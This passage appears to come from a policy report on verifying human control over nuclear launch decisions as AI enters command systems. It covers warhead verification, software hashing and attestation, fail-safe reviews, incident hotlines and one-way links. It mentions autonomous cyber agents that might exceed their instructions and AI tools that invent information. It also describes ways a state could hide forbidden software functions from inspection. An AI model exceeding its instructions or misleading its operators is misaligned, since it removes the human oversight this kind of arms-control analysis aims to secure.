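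Philippe and colleagues tested blocks of steel and aluminium instead of nuclear material, at one angle and one energy. The genuine item gave a flat result across all seven detectors. The system clearly detected three of the four fakes, in which the team had swapped the blocks from left to right, added a steel block or removed one. The fourth fake, with an aluminium block in place of a steel one, gave a less clear result, which had about a 1.3% probability of arising by chance. The team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

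The random assignment in step 3 guards against a host who prepares false detectors to match false warheads. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of one fake among 25 items, tested alongside a genuine reference. The host would escape only if the inspector happened to pair the fake with its false detectors, so he would be caught 96% of the time. The host does better by faking nearly everything. With nine fakes and one genuine reference, he has a one in ten chance that the reference receives the only genuine set of detectors, in which case he escapes. Otherwise, he escapes only if the measurement misses the mismatch. If it does so 10% of the time, his chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Further rounds would reduce that chance.

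### What the method takes for granted

A panel of American weapons-laboratory scientists reviewed the 2014 proposal in an exercise at Sandia National Laboratories. In their *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) objected that the method shows only that objects are the same. If nobody had independently confirmed the reference warhead, every container could be empty and still pass. Choosing the reference from a deployed missile would help, but the host might have put a fake there in advance.

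They also worried that a failed test could reveal the design even if the host had made an honest mistake rather than cheated. If the host placed a warhead slightly out of line with the detectors, the edges of its parts would appear in the picture. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the host's preloaded image, which reveals the design in reverse.

The panel thought the inspector's late choice was one of the most valuable parts of the method. The host must prepare everything before knowing which detectors the inspector will pair with which item, so the inspector gains confidence even though the host owns the equipment. Late choice doesn't depend on neutrons or bubbles, so it is the easiest part to apply elsewhere.

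Later work has mostly improved the physics. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed another interactive proof that would check a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either. In a 2018 simulation, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, lower-energy neutrons checked a weapon's core in less than a second. An experiment the following year, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used them to compare real objects behind a filter of unknown composition. The inspector could still calculate the combined mass of object and filter, so the host would have to add a kilogram or two of plutonium to the filter to make that figure useless. Researchers have since tried neural networks that work on encrypted data, but in *Homomorphic inference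 of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* they acknowledge that nobody has yet fully worked out the best procedure.

### Sealing software with a fingerprint

Radiation measurements don't carry over to software, but seals have an equivalent in the cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and it is impractical to reconstruct the file from the string or find another file that produces the same string. A state could therefore publish the hash of its launch software while keeping the software secret. If it later showed the file to an inspector, the inspector could compute the hash and confirm that the state had not altered the file since publishing it.

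*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system of this kind for warhead records. Each warhead has a "passport" that gains an entry whenever it moves, changes status or undergoes maintenance. The owner sends the other country only a hash of the entry. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite the history later. The owner adds a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise the other country could hash every plausible location and see which one matched. At agreed intervals, each side asks the other to reveal a few old entries and checks them against the hashes it received at the time.

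The system also produces a zero-knowledge proof that each new entry obeys the treaty, for example that the warhead has not moved to a forbidden site. Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented cloud computer, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, a country would need to store only about 22 gigabytes.

Researchers have proposed related tools for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests building controls into AI chips, because forbidden computations in a data centre leave no physical trace. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips of this kind for military systems such as drones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. These proposals concern warhead records, data centres and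 AI chips, so applying them to nuclear command, as the version below does, is an extrapolation.

A state would list the software modules that handle launch orders and publish a hash of each. Rivals would then choose some modules at random. For each one, a device both sides trusted would read the running code, compare its hash with the published one, test whether the module could send a launch order without a signal from a person, and show a green or red light. Many commercial computers already support the code check through a process called attestation. A chip measures the software the machine has loaded and signs the result with a key locked inside the chip, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running.

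### Twenty modules and five inspections

Suppose the state declares 20 modules, two of which break the promise, and inspectors test five at random. The chance of missing both bad modules is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%, so the inspectors have a 45% chance of finding at least one. To reach 90%, they would need to test 14. Testing five randomly chosen modules on each of four visits would also be enough, provided the state changed nothing between visits.

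These figures assume that inspectors recognise a bad module when they test it. If they recognise one only half the time, their chance with five tests falls to 24%.

| Where the breach is (invented example) | 5 modules tested | 10 tested | All 20 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 20 declared modules | 45% | 76% | 100% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise a breach half the time | 24% | 44% | 75% |
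| One of the 20 declared modules | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| A system the state did not declare | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters most, because a government that had decided to cheat could choose which row it was in. More inspections of the declared modules would not change that. The warhead methods have the same gap, because they can't find a warhead in an undeclared bunker. But Perry and Zhukov can rely on each country's own inventory being reasonably accurate, since a military that loses track of warheads risks theft or unauthorised use. A state that built a secret automatic launch system would have no similar reason to list it.

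Random errors would also cause trouble for honest states. If the device wrongly showed red in 5% of tests, a state that had kept its promise would have a 23% chance of at least one red light on each visit. Inspectors of command software could repeat a test, as warhead inspectors can, but a red light during a crisis might frighten a rival before they had time to do so.

### Identical code can do different things

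A matching hash proves that a module contains the code the state sealed, but not that the code is harmless. The Sandia panel's objection about empty containers is stronger here. Inspectors can choose a reference warhead from a missile because a state would normally arm its missiles with real warheads. Inspectors have no equivalent source of command software that everyone accepts as keeping humans in control, so all 20 modules could match their hashes and still contain the same forbidden function.

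Inspectors would therefore need evidence about behaviour. *Tools for Authentication* (White, 2008), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, defines authentication for arms control software as determining that a program performs only its intended purpose, correctly and reliably, over many years. That might be achievable for a small program. Software that releases an order only after two key switches have closed could be short enough for experts from both countries to read line by line, and mathematicians can prove that a short program behaves this way.

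In principle, the state could even prove this without showing the code, because zero-knowledge methods can confirm the result of any computation. But the computation required grows quickly. In Perry and Zhukov's system, checking a single update to one warhead's record involved about 23 million mathematical conditions. Much of that came from using both an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither country had to trust the other's. A newer type of hash would greatly reduce the work, but a launch network is far more complex than a record update.

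Machine-learning software is harder to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has nothing comparable for detecting harmful results in advance. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but they do not yet have methods that would settle an argument between experts, let alone governments. A hash can show that a warning filter is the same one the state tested last year, but not which missile tracks the filter would discard in an attack unlike any in its training data.

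Settings cause a similar problem even in simple software. Russian commanders could re-aim their missiles with a message over Signal-A, without replacing any code. A launch module might likewise behave well until it received a particular command, which would leave its hash unchanged. The state would have to seal the settings along with the code, and the device would have to check both.

Updates are another problem, because every security patch changes the hash. Waiting for inspectors before installing a patch would leave a known weakness open in the state's most sensitive network, but if the state didn't have to wait, it could install a forbidden function the day after an inspection and call it a patch. Chained hashes like those in the warhead passport would at least give rivals a complete record of when the code had changed, and they could ask to test the latest version. But a sudden series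 of updates might make them think the state was preparing for war.

### A foreign box on the launch line

Britain and Norway faced the question of whether both sides could trust the inspection device, and the problem is worse for launch software. A warhead inspection takes minutes or hours, and the host can keep the device afterwards, but a device that continuously checked launch software would stay in place for years. Commanders would fear that a device built by a rival contained a way to block their orders, and the rival would fear that one built by the state contained a hidden bypass.

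Joint design would help, as it did with the British-Norwegian box. Engineers could also make extra devices and let inspectors pick some at random to take home and dismantle, much as inspectors in the neutron method may keep some of the detectors. At Sandia, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, explored whether supplying a box and its software separately would make it more trustworthy. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), also at Sandia, proposed in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* doing more of the work in software, because information barriers typically need inconvenient custom hardware. Researchers working with Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* project published papers in December 2025 and January 2026 on finding tampered radiation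 instruments by feeding them unusual inputs and comparing their responses. This work is about measuring instruments, which do far less than a command network.

Another choice is between a device that reports and one that enforces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a state could stop a reporting device at any moment and then break its promise, but argues that reporting could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. An enforcing device would physically block any order that lacked a person's approval. This would be a much stronger guarantee, but a fault in the device could also stop a legitimate order, and a military worried about surviving a first strike would probably never accept that risk.

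Even a perfect device would detect only a signal from a key switch, and a wire that closed the same circuit would produce the same signal. Fingerprint readers or personal codes would make this cheating harder, but the state issues the codes and enrols the fingerprints, so it could give them to a machine.

### What the answers give away

The inspections might also help an enemy plan an attack. The list of modules would be a rough map of the network. If the state hashed commercial software without adding a secret random number, a rival could compare the result with hashes of every known version and learn which security flaws the software had. If a device sent regular reports abroad, an attacker would know that a strike on its link had worked when the reports stopped.

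An inspector who chooses the questions can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers. For example, a warning filter might ignore any object slower than some secret speed between zero and eight kilometres per second. An inspector who could feed it simulated tracks and see only whether it raised an alert would start at four kilometres per second, then try two or six depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten answers, she would know the secret speed to within about eight metres per second, and her government could try to design a missile that flew slower than the threshold.

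Under the definition that Philippe, Barak and Glaser use for warheads, a test reveals nothing if every object that has the agreed property gives the same result. All genuine warheads of one type produce a blank picture, so the blank picture contains no secrets. The answer to "Can this module release an order without two key switches?" would also reveal nothing, because every honest state would give the same one. But the answer to "Does this filter raise an alert for this track?" could reveal something about a state's alert thresholds, which might differ between honest states. Inspectors would need to ask questions like the second to find out whether warning officers could catch the software's mistakes.

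### The claims that might survive

Some claims could still be checked, most easily those about records. A state could log every drill in which officers received a simulated warning, noting whether the attack was real in the scenario and whether the officers accepted the warning. It would publish only a hash of each entry. Years later, when the details no longer mattered, a rival could pick entries at random and ask to see them. It could then check whether they showed officers sometimes rejecting false warnings and whether anyone had altered them since the hashes were published. It could not check whether the entries were true when written, and a fake drill log would be much easier to maintain than a fake warhead inventory.

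| Claim | Could a rival confirm it? | What it would still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A declared module still runs the code the state sealed | Yes, if both sides trust the device | That the code is harmless |
| A small release program needs signals from two key switches | Probably, by reading the code together or by mathematical proof | That people closed the switches |
| The state has not altered its log of past drills | Yes | That the log was honest to begin with |
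| Warning software will not mislead the officers who use it | No | Almost everything |
| A person made the decision to launch | No | That the codes came from the leader and not from a machine |
| No other route to the missiles exists | No | The state's own list of systems |

A rival could confirm claims about part of the "executing" stage in the 2022 pledge and very little of the "informing" stage. Such checks would do almost nothing directly to verify the Lima sentence, because it concerns only the decision, and no device can detect a decision.

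Confirming the second claim could still make cheating harder. If a state had agreed to inspections of the program that releases its launch orders, it could no longer automate launches by quietly changing it. The state would have to build a separate way to send orders to its missiles, which foreign intelligence services would be more likely to notice than a few changed lines of code.

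## Proposals for showing human control without revealing secrets

Most of the experts working on this problem in 2026 wanted something less intrusive than a foreign device on a launch line. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. At a panel in Washington that September, Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, called the Lima sentence an important starting point. He hoped the coming Trump–Xi meeting would begin the harder work of turning it into concrete measures.

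Some of the measures governments could use to show human control reveal only how a state defines its terms, while others would let rivals watch its officers at work or look at its wiring.

### A shared vocabulary

The least revealing measure would be to agree on definitions. According to AsiaOne, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged Washington and Beijing in September 2026 to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same language to justify different levels of automation. Jiang takes part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue helps inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed its latest proposals.

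Nuclear rivals have worked on definitions before. After the Cold War, an American commission on nuclear safety suggested strengthening work with Russia on a lexicon of command-and-control terms and an overview of the two countries' command structures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). In 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, an effort led by China.

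A vocabulary for human control would have to describe tasks, because command structures differ between states. Shanahan acknowledges that no other nuclear state organises its decisions exactly as the United States does. He also separates command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can affect both. A faulty program might misroute an order, while a persuasive one might change what a commander believes. A definition that covered only equipment would leave out AI's influence on the commander.

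One entry might say that a warning has been "humanly assessed" only if an officer judged whether an attack was under way and could see each sensor's own readings, including any tracks the software discarded. A state whose software hid those tracks would then be in breach, and its engineers would know it. Their knowledge matters because insiders revealed most of what the public knows about Perimeter.

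Definitions of AI itself may be easier to agree on than they seem. Perry World House points out that private companies develop much of the technology, so its testing standards are already partly public and governments could cite them without discussing classified programmes. It also thinks critics overstate the problem of rapid technical change, because the pace that matters is how quickly militaries can absorb a technology, which is slow.

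Governments could also publish doctrine stating which tasks software may perform. American statements leave this unclear. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Yet *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continued in areas such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Both accounts could be true, because a command can rely on AI for analysis and keep it away from launch orders.

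A task-by-task account of what humans and machines do in nuclear decisions would reveal little, but other countries could not check it. A state could publish a false account, just as the United States or Russia could have lied in 1994 when they pledged to stop aiming missiles at each other. The account's definitions of each task would still help other governments state exactly what they were accusing the state of.

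### Functions that AI will never perform

The next step would be a list of prohibited tasks. Jiang proposed that Washington and Beijing agree not to let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted to protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She argued that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

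A longer list could settle some of the disputes over the 2022 pledge, because governments would no longer have to argue about whether each listed task was "critical". The list might prohibit software from declaring an attack on its own, writing a strike option that no planner has examined, creating or changing a launch order, or replacing a launch crew. It could explicitly allow software to encrypt messages, schedule maintenance and look for intruders in the network.

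Most of the prohibited tasks would take place out of sight, so that part of the list would be no easier to check than the detargeting promise. Sisson's rule differs because it concerns what one state's AI does inside the other state's network, where the victim might detect the intrusion and have its own evidence. The victim still might not be able to tell whether a person had started the attack, but it could demand an explanation.

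The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for a rule of this kind. It prohibited ships from simulating attacks by aiming their guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Sailors on the threatened ship could see a violation, and neither navy had to let anyone aboard.

The tasks left out of a list of prohibitions also reveal information. If Russia agreed to every prohibition except the one on automated crews, American planners would draw conclusions about Perimeter. A government that wanted to hide such a system would have a reason to reject the whole list or insist on vague wording. It could also accept the list and reclassify its software, for example by calling a program that declares attacks an "advisory tool" because an officer forwards the result.

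### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear forces and command systems for ways someone could use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) includes limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use, and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, among the safeguards such a review might consider. He stresses that countries can conduct these reviews without treaties or verification.

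The United States has carried out two fail-safe reviews of its nuclear weapons. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee for the first, with the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick as chair. To keep the review independent, the committee heard from outside experts, used "red teams" to challenge its thinking and considered dissenting views. In 1992 it approved more than 50 steps, Andreasen writes. The government released the final report only in redacted form and kept most of the recommendations secret, including a whole section on reducing risks with China.

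Even that limited publication let outsiders follow one recommendation to completion. The review considered putting coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea. Later Pentagon documents referred to plans for the locks, and NTI concluded from secondary sources that the Navy finished adding them to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. NTI found little public information about what became of the proposals for destroying missiles in flight or improving other parts of the command system.

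In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a second review, similar to the first, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review specified that these systems included NC3 and those for warning of and assessing an attack. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI offers the 1992 report and the text of the 2022 law for download there, but nothing from the 2024 review. Foreign governments can therefore see what Congress asked for, but not what the reviewers found about AI or whether they looked at it in detail.

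Isabelle Williams of NTI has since argued in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that every nuclear-armed state needs new reviews that take account of AI. She writes that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

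The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a framework for the Pentagon under which reviewers could measure how often an AI tool invents information when it works with realistic data. They could also test the tool with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because people in those conditions may rely on it more. Teams posing as enemies could attack both the software and its users, for example by corrupting the software's training data. The federation also wants two Pentagon bodies, the research agency DARPA and the digital and AI office, to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees US nuclear modernisation and has no members who specialise in AI.

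*Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) presents a framework that other countries could use. Developed for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, the framework combines guardrails, such as training, best practices and unilateral pledges, with a checklist of open-ended questions that a government answers for itself. The one-page version, European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024), covers human errors during operations and wider threats to the balance of power.

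A public summary could describe the review without describing the weaknesses it found. It might state whether the reviewers had access to warning software, whether any of them worked outside the military, how many recommendations they made and how many the government had carried out. It could also report whether they found any way for software to send a launch order without human action. Naming a specific weakness could help an attacker, and even announcing a repair might suggest where to look for similar faults.

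A dishonest government could exclude a secret system from the review or appoint reviewers who would not ask about it. But if it appointed independent experts with full access, it would have to deceive them or let them in on the secret, and either would increase the number of people who might later expose it. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends independent reviewers from varied backgrounds and oversight by Congress. These conditions would be hard to reproduce in China or Russia, where the legislature does not oversee the leadership in the same way.

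NTI and its partners have held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A 2025 policy brief by Julia Berghofer, listed in the European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction*, sets out how Britain and France could do more, separately and together. These two countries seem the most likely to hold the next review, since their forces are smaller and they have already made the 2022 pledge. A review could find dangerous faults even if nobody abroad believed the published summary, much as aiming missiles at the ocean reduced danger even though outsiders could not confirm it.

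### Telling a rival when AI goes wrong

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a strategic ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. They sent these notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had agreed to create the previous year. War on the Rocks (2026), an American national security publication, traces the centres to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving launch notifications under the 1988 agreement.

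Compliance with that agreement is mostly easy to verify, because a satellite can detect a launch and a missing notification is obvious within minutes. AI incidents are much harder to detect from abroad. If Chinese warning software mistook a rocket test for an attack and a duty officer rejected the alarm, Americans would probably never learn about it unless China told them.

An incident that affected the other country would be easier to notice. Jiang proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for such incidents, in addition to the AI incident channel that the two governments have since agreed to create. For example, one side's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might interpret the response as an attack unless someone called to explain it.

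Some of the incidents may not involve weapons or networks. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A rule that covered only faults inside nuclear command systems would miss such a case.

Governments could also provide direct evidence of human control by reporting false alarms that never left their own command centres. For example, a government might disclose that its software reported a missile launch and that officers rejected the report four minutes later. Several years of such notices would show roughly where the military used AI and whether people corrected its mistakes. However, a rival who knew when an error occurred might work out what caused it and try to cause it again. Governments could reduce this danger by reporting incidents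 once a year without exact dates, but then nobody could use the notices to calm a crisis.

A state could cheat by staying silent about embarrassing failures, as most governments probably would. It could also deliberately break into a rival's warning network, then blame a malfunctioning AI agent to avoid retaliation. The rival would need more than an apology, such as a prompt end to the intrusion or records of what the agent had done.

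Notifications are useful only if they reach the right people in time. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 research rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crews who raised the alarm. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing US–China military hotline would work in a crisis, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that lower-ranking Chinese officers can't respond until top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. Such a hotline might help the governments explain an incident afterwards, but would be of little use while missiles appeared to be in the air.

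### A visit to the training room

American launch crews practise on simulators that reproduce their consoles, so foreign visitors could watch the human steps without entering a working command post. A crew might receive practice orders, compare their codes, reject an invalid order and turn the keys for a valid one. Officers in a mock warning centre could receive alerts based on an invented country's missiles and explain why they believed or rejected each alert.

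Visitors would learn more if they could choose part of the drill at the last moment, as inspectors do in the neutron method for warheads. They might toss a coin before each of ten alerts to decide whether it simulates a real attack or a false alarm. Officers who were only guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of judging all ten correctly.

But the host would run the simulator and could secretly pass the right answers to the officers. A perfect score might be less convincing than a record with a few mistakes, although a careful host could stage the mistakes too. The larger weakness is that the simulator and the rules of the drill may not match what the military would use in wartime.

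Visits would expose working habits even if every target and code were fictional. A rival could time each step, count the people involved and see which colleagues the officers telephoned for confirmation. It could then plan an attack that left the officers too little time for these steps or cut those telephone lines. Scripted timings would hide some of this, but also whether officers normally had time to disagree, which is one of the main things visitors would want to know.

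New START's exhibitions of new missiles are a precedent for showing equipment, and the Vienna Document is one for showing military activity. Under the Vienna Document, which developed from the 1975 Helsinki agreement between Western and Soviet-bloc states, countries across Europe and North America exchange information about their armed forces, host visits to air bases and let foreigners observe some exercises. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop supplying this information. Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon, as War on the Rocks points out, and a state under pressure may abandon them when its neighbours need them most.

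### Exercises with both sides in the room

In a joint exercise, officers from rival states would work through an imaginary crisis. An AI system might report a launch that had not occurred, and the officers would have to decide what to tell their leaders and whether to call the other side. Each team would see how the other responded to events neither had scripted, which a visitor watching a prepared drill would not see.

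The European Leadership Network's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* suggests using "digital twins", simulated copies of a system that people can experiment on without touching the original. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear countries, could identify safeguards for nuclear-weapon states to test in their own simulated command systems. The states could use the same simulations for crisis exercises and fail-safe reviews. They would probably never share an accurate copy of a real command network, but they could build a simplified simulation for a fictional country.

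In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where US and Russian officers would exchange data on missile and space launches around the clock. The two countries had already tried a temporary version in Colorado. For several weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched US warning data together, in case computer faults caused by the date change produced false alarms. The Moscow centre never opened. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations between the governments later deteriorated.

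Officers at the Moscow centre would have received processed information, such as the time and place of a launch, without the raw sensor data. This would have protected many secrets, but not all. Russia knew when it launched its own missiles, so it could have compared those times with the American reports to estimate how quickly US sensors detected them and which launches they missed.

A centre like this would provide fairly weak evidence of human control, because a launch report does not show whether a person or a program assessed the launch. It would be more useful for checking warnings. In 1979 American staff discovered their mistake by contacting the people who ran the sensors. At the centre, staff could also ask a foreign officer beside them, who would have information from a separate set of satellites.

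His answer would help most when the suspected attack came from a third country. If Americans thought that Russia had launched, a Russian officer's denial would reassure them little, since he would also deny a real surprise attack, or might not have been told about it. Exercises have a similar limit, because officers could follow the official procedure perfectly in front of foreigners without revealing what their superiors expected in wartime. They might also reveal habits that help an enemy, who could, for example, fabricate the kind of evidence that persuades them to wait.

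### Keeping warning and launch apart

The most demanding measure would be to change the equipment so that warning software could not send a launch order, then show a rival how the arrangement worked. A one-way data link is a simple way to do part of this. One end of an optical cable has a light source and the other has only a detector, so signals can travel in only one direction.

A launch network needs to report faults to headquarters, and a one-way link could carry those reports out without letting anything in. Orders could enter only at a console, where two officers would have to check the message and turn physical keys too far apart for one person to reach both. Warning software could still produce a false alarm, but it would have no path for sending the missiles an order.

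Inspectors could examine a one-way link without reading any software or learning any targets. Software updates would not need approval, because the link is made one-way by leaving out hardware. But inspectors would have to know where the link was and what it connected, and an enemy could use that information to isolate the missiles. Governments might therefore prefer to show a spare unit and explain the design. In 1992 the American commission considered sharing selected safety and control technologies with other countries case by case. States could share one-way links similarly, though sharing the design would not prove that anyone had installed it.

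A state determined to cheat would leave the approved link in place and build another route, or bypass the keys. The United States would have to protect several legitimate routes, including its launch aircraft, and Russia would have to explain how Perimeter's rockets fit the rule.

The coded locks on American submarines are the nearest precedent for a physical safeguard that followed a review. They make it harder for a crew to launch without authority from above, but they would not stop a machine that held the codes, and no foreign inspector checked that the Navy had installed them.

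Military plans, however, are moving toward more connected systems. General Cotton wanted AI to help integrate nuclear and conventional capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association, and commanders value networks that can reroute messages after an attack. Each added connection helps a network survive, but it is also another path that engineers would have to separate from AI. A military could probably keep one-way links around the final launch equipment and still connect its other systems. Isolating the information that reaches a leader would be much harder, and Shanahan considers that information the more dangerous route for AI's influence.

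### When a modest step looks like proof

These measures differ in how easily another government could discover a lie.

| Measure | What it could support | What might expose a false claim | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and published doctrine | What the state thinks it has promised | An insider or a leaked document | Joint nuclear glossary, 2015 |
| List of prohibited AI functions | Specific limits on informing and executing | An intrusion into the rival's own network | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
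| Fail-safe review with a public summary | That independent people looked for faults | A reviewer, or a repair that never appears | US review, 1992 |
| Notice of AI incidents | That people caught some errors | An incident that affects the other country | Launch notification, 1988 |
| Visit to training equipment | That a human procedure exists | A mismatch with other intelligence | Vienna Document visits |
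| Joint exercise | How some officers handle doubtful warnings | Different behaviour in a real crisis | Joint warning centre, agreed in 2000 |
| Technical separation | That one route excludes warning software | Discovery of a second route | Coded submarine locks, 1990s |

An honest state and a dishonest one might take many of these steps for the same reasons. Suppose a government believes there is an 80% chance that its rival is keeping humans in control. It also believes an honest rival would agree to a training visit 50% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time. Agreement should then raise the government's estimate only to about 83%, and refusal should lower it only to about 77%, because honest states also have good reasons to refuse.

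Suppose the rival takes five such steps, including a visit, a joint exercise and a published list. If each step were equally hard for a dishonest state, regardless of the steps it had already taken, the five together would raise the estimate to about 92%. But a state with one hidden automatic route could take all five without changing that route. In that case, the estimate should stay at about 83%, just as five displays fed by one program do not make a warning more reliable.

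A step is better evidence of honesty when it is harder for a dishonest state to take. If an honest rival would agree to separate its networks half the time and a dishonest one only 10% of the time, agreement would raise the estimated chance that the rival is honest from 80% to about 95%. These figures assume that separation would seriously disrupt a dishonest state's plans. If that state already had another route to its missiles, separating the declared one would disrupt little, and agreement would be much weaker evidence. All these numbers are invented, but a government could use its own estimates to decide which steps to ask for.

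The secrecy objection also grows stronger as measures accumulate. A visitor might learn how long officers take to assess a warning, an exercise might reveal whom they call, and an inspection might reveal which link carries the order. An attacker who combined these facts would know more than the host meant to disclose through any one measure. China would risk more than the United States, because a demonstration would reveal procedures that China has kept private but would mostly repeat what the United States has already made public.

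Supporters of modest measures can reply that such measures also create a pattern of normal behaviour. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from agreed expectations could give early warning. If China had hosted American visitors every year and then cancelled, Washington would at least know to ask why. But New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a cancellation may mean very little. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and distract governments from the practical benefits.

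Political leaders also have an incentive to exaggerate, as Clinton did when he told audiences that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. A president who had arranged a successful training visit could easily announce that China had proved humans controlled its nuclear weapons. Officials could make that harder by publishing a short joint statement after each visit or exercise, listing what the visitors saw and which parts of the warning and launch systems they did not.
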